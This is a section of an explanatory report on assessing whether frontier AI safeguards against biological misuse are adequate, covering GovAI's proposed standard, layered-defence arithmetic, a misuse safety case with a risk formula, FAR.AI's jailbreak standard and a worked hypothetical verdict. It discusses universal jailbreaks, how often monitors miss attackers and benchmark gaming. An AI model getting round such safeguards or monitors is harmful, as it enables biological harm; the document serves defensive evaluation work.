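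Congress may return to the subject soon. MeriTalk reports that Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the GAO's covert tests, will chair the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee in the new Congress. She wants legislation quickly and has promised that one of the committee's first hearings will examine AI's risks to homeland security and critical infrastructure. The GAO didn't test biological safeguards, so senators would learn more about those safeguards from witnesses who have attacked them, especially if the companies agreed beforehand to let the witnesses disclose how long the attacks took.

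## Combining the evidence into a judgement of adequacy

An assessor who has refusal rates, hours of attack, a list of untested routes and an auditor's report still has to decide whether the safeguards are good enough. Developers already make this decision for themselves. Anthropic's May 2025 report on its AI Safety Level 3 protections, for example, includes a chapter called "Overall Sufficiency of Safeguards". But there is no agreed method, so two careful people could reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence.

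### GovAI's proposed standard

GovAI's 2026 report *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* tries to supply such a method. It makes seven recommendations under four principles.

Two recommendations would make companies' safeguards easier to compare. The first is for developers to report how their safeguards score on shared benchmarks, with separate results for each category of biological risk and the rate at which they wrongly block harmless prompts. The second is for them to report, in a standard form, how easily attackers get past the safeguards and how well the model performs once they do. Results by category would expose gaps like the one in BioTIER, where many of the failures of the most cautious models fell in one theme.

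Another recommendation is to judge each major deployment configuration separately. For example, Fable and Mythos would each need their own judgement, even though they have identical weights.

GovAI also wants developers to specify how safeguard requirements tighten as a model becomes more dangerous within one capability tier, and how they reassess their safeguards after new findings. The first of these would fill a gap. Anthropic and OpenAI both place their leading models between their lower and higher thresholds, a range that includes models that barely help a novice and models that can almost replace a scarce specialist.

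The last two recommendations protect legitimate science. As models become more capable, developers would give vetted researchers trusted access and add other oversight wherever they loosen the model's own restrictions.

GovAI also sketches how an evaluator could combine the results into "safeguard levels", each adequate against a different kind of attacker. A RAND strategy summarised in Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* supports this idea. RAND argues that restrictions on information and materials might stop an individual with few resources, but that a state might get around them and have to be deterred in other ways.

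A composite level can mislead if the evaluator averages the scores for different access routes. Suppose a model's safeguards score 9 out of 10 on its developer's app and 1 out of 10 through a cloud reseller. The average is 5, but an attacker can choose the reseller. Strong monitoring can make up for weak refusals only on the same route, so the level should reflect the weakest route that the attacker in question could use.

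GovAI acknowledges that today's evaluations mostly cover safeguards on the model itself and leave out access controls and monitoring after release. It offers a preliminary list of questions about these, but no established way to score the answers. This gap is serious because access control may matter most. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that focuses on specialised biological models, calls it the most consequential layer because it determines whether anyone can enforce the later ones.

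### How much several layers add

If three safeguards each miss 10% of harmful attempts, together they let through 0.1% if their misses are independent, and 10% if the same attempts get past all three.

A small overlap in what the layers miss is enough to lose most of the benefit of combining them. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 attempts use a trick that defeats all three layers, and the other misses are unrelated. About 11 attempts then get through, compared with about 1 if all the misses were unrelated.

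A tester who checked each layer separately would measure the same 10% miss rate in all of these cases. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) explains why developers need to test layers both separately and together. Separate tests locate each layer's weaknesses, while combined tests show more clearly how the whole system will behave in use.

The calculation also assumes that any layer can block an attempt on its own, which neither stage of OpenAI's monitor for ChatGPT agent can do. If both stages must flag a response to block it, and each independently misses 10% of harmful responses, together they catch 81% (0.9 × 0.9) and miss 19%.

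Even an accurate figure for the whole system only describes individual attempts, and an attacker who finds a trick that defeats every layer can use it again on the next question. To judge the danger, an assessor also needs to know how long it takes to find such a trick and how long it keeps working.

### From attackers' time to expected risk

A safety case can connect those times to the harm that safeguards are meant to prevent. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two kinds, in which a developer argues either that its model lacks the ability to cause harm or that attackers have tested the safeguards hard enough to show that they work. But it says researchers still need a way to relate the difficulty of an attack to the overall risk.

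*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way for an imaginary developer to combine the evidence into a judgement of adequacy. Specialists first write a set of harmful requests that represent one route to large-scale harm. Hired attackers then try to get answers to these requests, and the developer records how many answers each attacker has obtained after each hour of work. A separate test measures how much time an attacker would lose to account bans, and the developer adds this to the time spent on the attack.

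The next step estimates how many people would keep going for that long. The expected harm per year is:

R = a · D · ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here *a* is the number of attempts per year and *D* is the average damage if one succeeds. The function *f(t)* describes how much time attackers are willing to spend, and *p(t)* is the chance of success after time *t*. Safeguards lower *p(t)*, because attackers who have to spend time evading them take longer to reach the same chance of success. To find the risk that the model adds, the developer calculates *R* with the protected model and subtracts what *R* would be if the model didn't exist.

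For example, suppose a novice needs answers to 100 requests and can use two a day. With an unprotected model, this takes 50 days and gives a 1% chance of success. If there are two attempts a year and half of them last 50 days, the expected number of successes is 2 × 0.5 × 0.01, or one per century. Now suppose that getting past the safeguards adds 150 days and only one attempt in 20 lasts the full 200. The expected number falls to one per thousand years. (These numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves out the risk without any AI.)

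If a novice can find a universal jailbreak in seven hours, about as long as the UK institute's experts needed in 2025, the project takes 51 days instead of 200. Nearly all of the protection is then gone unless the developer notices the jailbreak and fixes it. The speed of the fix and the chance of a ban can therefore matter more than the time an attacker needs to find the first jailbreak.

In the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, an imaginary developer updates its safeguards every 24 hours, keeps paying people to attack them after release, and promises to reduce any excessive risk to an acceptable level within a month, restricting access to the model if necessary. In one simulation where the safeguards suddenly failed, the risk took three months to exceed the acceptable level, so a month was fast enough. But the one-month limit is arbitrary, and it would be far too slow if a jailbreak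 let someone cause great harm within days.

### The assumptions behind the safety case

The risk model depends on six assumptions. The first three are that novices need at least two weeks to succeed, that the number of attempts per year is fixed, and that attempts are independent. The other three are that the AI affects the risk only by changing how long an attempt takes, that novices send a protected model the same requests in the same order as they would send an unprotected one, and that they benefit from only a fixed number of answers a day.

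The simulation also assumes that once the safeguards fail, the model gives as much help as an unprotected one. It assumes that a person's progress from then on depends only on how far they have already got and which model they use, and that the release of a jailbreak doesn't change how many people try or when.

Clymer and colleagues admit that some of the six assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can choose cautious values to compensate. For example, a developer can assume that novices use more answers a day than they really could, but it is much harder to find a cautious value for the number of people who would try after seeing a working jailbreak on a public forum. Those attempts also wouldn't be independent, because they would all use the same jailbreak.

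The argument also covers only novices, defined as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. It requires the developer to show that the model can't add too much risk in any other way. This becomes harder as models approach CB-2 or Critical, and a developer whose model reached either level would need a different safety case for expert teams.

Expert judgement is the main evidence on several crucial points, including whether the requests are representative and whether the risk estimates are cautious enough. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. It is useful mainly because it requires developers to write down their assumptions, which lets outsiders dispute specific ones.

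### A standard that can only fail a system

FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards (Timm et al.) avoids most of these estimates by using a simpler test. The standard lists common jailbreaking techniques and requires that no known or easily discovered combination of them reliably gets dangerous help from the model. Companies can meet this requirement with defences that their competitors already use and have publicly described.

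Failing a test therefore exposes a gap that the developer could have closed, but passing doesn't rule out that other attacks would work. For example, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, but AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that someone found a universal jailbreak that got the same model to help with cyberattacks.

The automated graders make the standard more lopsided in biology. They missed about a third of the successful biology jailbreaks but counted none of the 19 failed ones as successes. Nineteen is a small sample, but it suggests that a result showing the biology safeguards failed is more trustworthy than one showing they held.

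An assessor can use the standard to reject a deployment before spending months on a safety case. At present, none of the four companies' newest tested models fails the standard on biology alone, so it can't settle whether their safeguards are adequate.

### A worked verdict

Larch, a hypothetical company, sells a model through its own app and a cloud reseller. It says its safeguards keep the risk from novices low. The table shows each check an assessor makes.

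| Check | Invented evidence | What it supports | What the assessor has to guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise | The framework says risk will stay "low" | Larch has accepted a duty but set no pass mark | What "low" means |
| Capability | With refusals off, the model beats most experts on written tests; specialists doubt it could replace them | The model needs safeguards against novices | That it falls short of the higher threshold |
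| Layers | Of 1,000 attacks, refusals miss 100, the classifier misses 50, and both miss 20 | The layers share weaknesses, since unrelated misses would overlap on only 5 | Whether real attacks resemble these |
| Plain requests | The model refuses 96% of risky prompts and answers 95% of harmless ones | Direct questions rarely work, at a tolerable cost to biologists | Whether the failures fall in one theme |
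| Invited attackers | They find a universal jailbreak after 60 hours; Larch repairs it in four days; 120 more hours find nothing | Jailbreaks now turn up less than about once in 40 hours | How much less |
| Uninvited attackers | The model passes a test with fixed attacks | Common techniques don't work reliably | How it resists attackers who adapt |
| Other routes | Nobody has tested the reseller | Nothing about the reseller | Whether the classifier runs there |
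| Monitoring | Staff catch 24 of 30 hired biologists within three weeks | They miss about one ordinary project in five | How many careful attackers they miss |
| Audit | A paid reviewer, free to publish, confirms the app's results | Larch didn't hide bad results for the app | Whether later updates weakened it |

Larch gave no pass mark, so the assessor sets it at less than one universal jailbreak per 100 hours of expert work. The tests don't show that Larch meets this mark. By the earlier formula, ruling out a higher rate with 95% confidence would take 300 hours without a jailbreak, and Larch has only 120.

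The assessor next considers whether monitoring would catch people who jailbreak the model. Suppose, as a guess, that one determined novice in ten obtains a working jailbreak. Monitoring misses one project in five. If these failures are unrelated, about 2% of determined novices would get a jailbreak and avoid detection. If the people who find jailbreaks are also the ones who avoid detection, the figure could be as high as 10%. They would still need materials and laboratory skill, so neither figure is the chance of an attack.

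Larch can reasonably keep selling the model through its app for now, provided that testers complete the 300 hours. The four-day repair and the monitoring results justify some patience. The assessor shouldn't approve the reseller's version, because nobody knows whether the classifier runs there. Larch could probably find out in an afternoon by sending test prompts to that version, so it should do this first.

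There is no evidence that the safeguards would stop an expert team, because every test concerned novices or ordinary projects. Larch's claim to be safe from such a team depends entirely on the judgement that its model can't replace a specialist. If that judgement changed, the whole verdict would have to change too.

A different assessor could choose 50 hours instead of 100, or guess that one novice in three finds a jailbreak. Larch could then dispute a particular number, which is more useful than arguing over whether the safeguards are "robust".

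### False precision, gaming and disclosure

Critics can object that calculations like these make guesses look more accurate than they are. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* describes successful biological attacks as exceedingly rare and the evidence behind the most serious warnings as limited. With so few cases, an estimate of attempts per year could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

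Clymer and colleagues reply that an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none, as long as people treat its results with caution. An assessor can also be more confident about how much the safeguards help than about how much danger remains, although both depend on guesses about attackers' persistence. In the example with 50 and 200 days, safeguards cut the risk to a tenth whether there are two attempts a year or 20, because the number of attempts multiplies the risk with and without safeguards equally, as does the damage per attack.

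The objection is much stronger when a developer compares such an estimate with a fixed limit. An estimated risk of 0.0009 does not show that a limit of 0.001 has been met if the true risk could be ten times higher. Cautious assumptions help, but Clymer and colleagues warn that too many of them would cause constant false alarms and burden companies unnecessarily.

Developers can also game shared tests by training their models on the exact questions. A rule based on one number, such as xAI's limit of 1 answer in 20 restricted queries, is particularly vulnerable to this. According to a passage quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), xAI planned to add thresholds based on other benchmarks, which would make the rule somewhat harder to game.

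Marshall and colleagues also warn that companies that all follow the same standard could develop the same blind spots. They recommend varying the attacks and revising the standard regularly. Human attackers who choose their own methods are a good complement, because a developer can't train on attacks that nobody has tried yet.

Abandoning shared tests would probably be worse. Marshall and colleagues found that, for the vast majority of the risky questions, at least one of their 52 models would answer, so an attacker only has to find the right model for each question. Shared tests show where these gaps are. If every capable model reliably refused a category of question, an attacker could not get answers by switching models.

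The objection that disclosing detailed results could help attackers also applies to GovAI's own proposal, because a public score for each category of biological risk would show where a model is weakest. SecureBio avoided this problem with BioTIER by reporting a weak theme without naming it. Developers could likewise publish their worst category score without naming the category, and give the full breakdown to vetted assessors.

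Some organisations already share sensitive evidence with vetted readers. FAR.AI gives its unredacted report on request to governments, safety institutes, developers and established security researchers. SecureBio reviewed the unredacted chemical and biological section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. A summary in Homeland Security Newswire's *Ending Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research* calls this review the first of its kind. The public still has to trust the vetted readers, so those readers should be free to publish their verdict even when they can't publish their reasons. How many hours attackers needed and how long a repair took can be public from the start.
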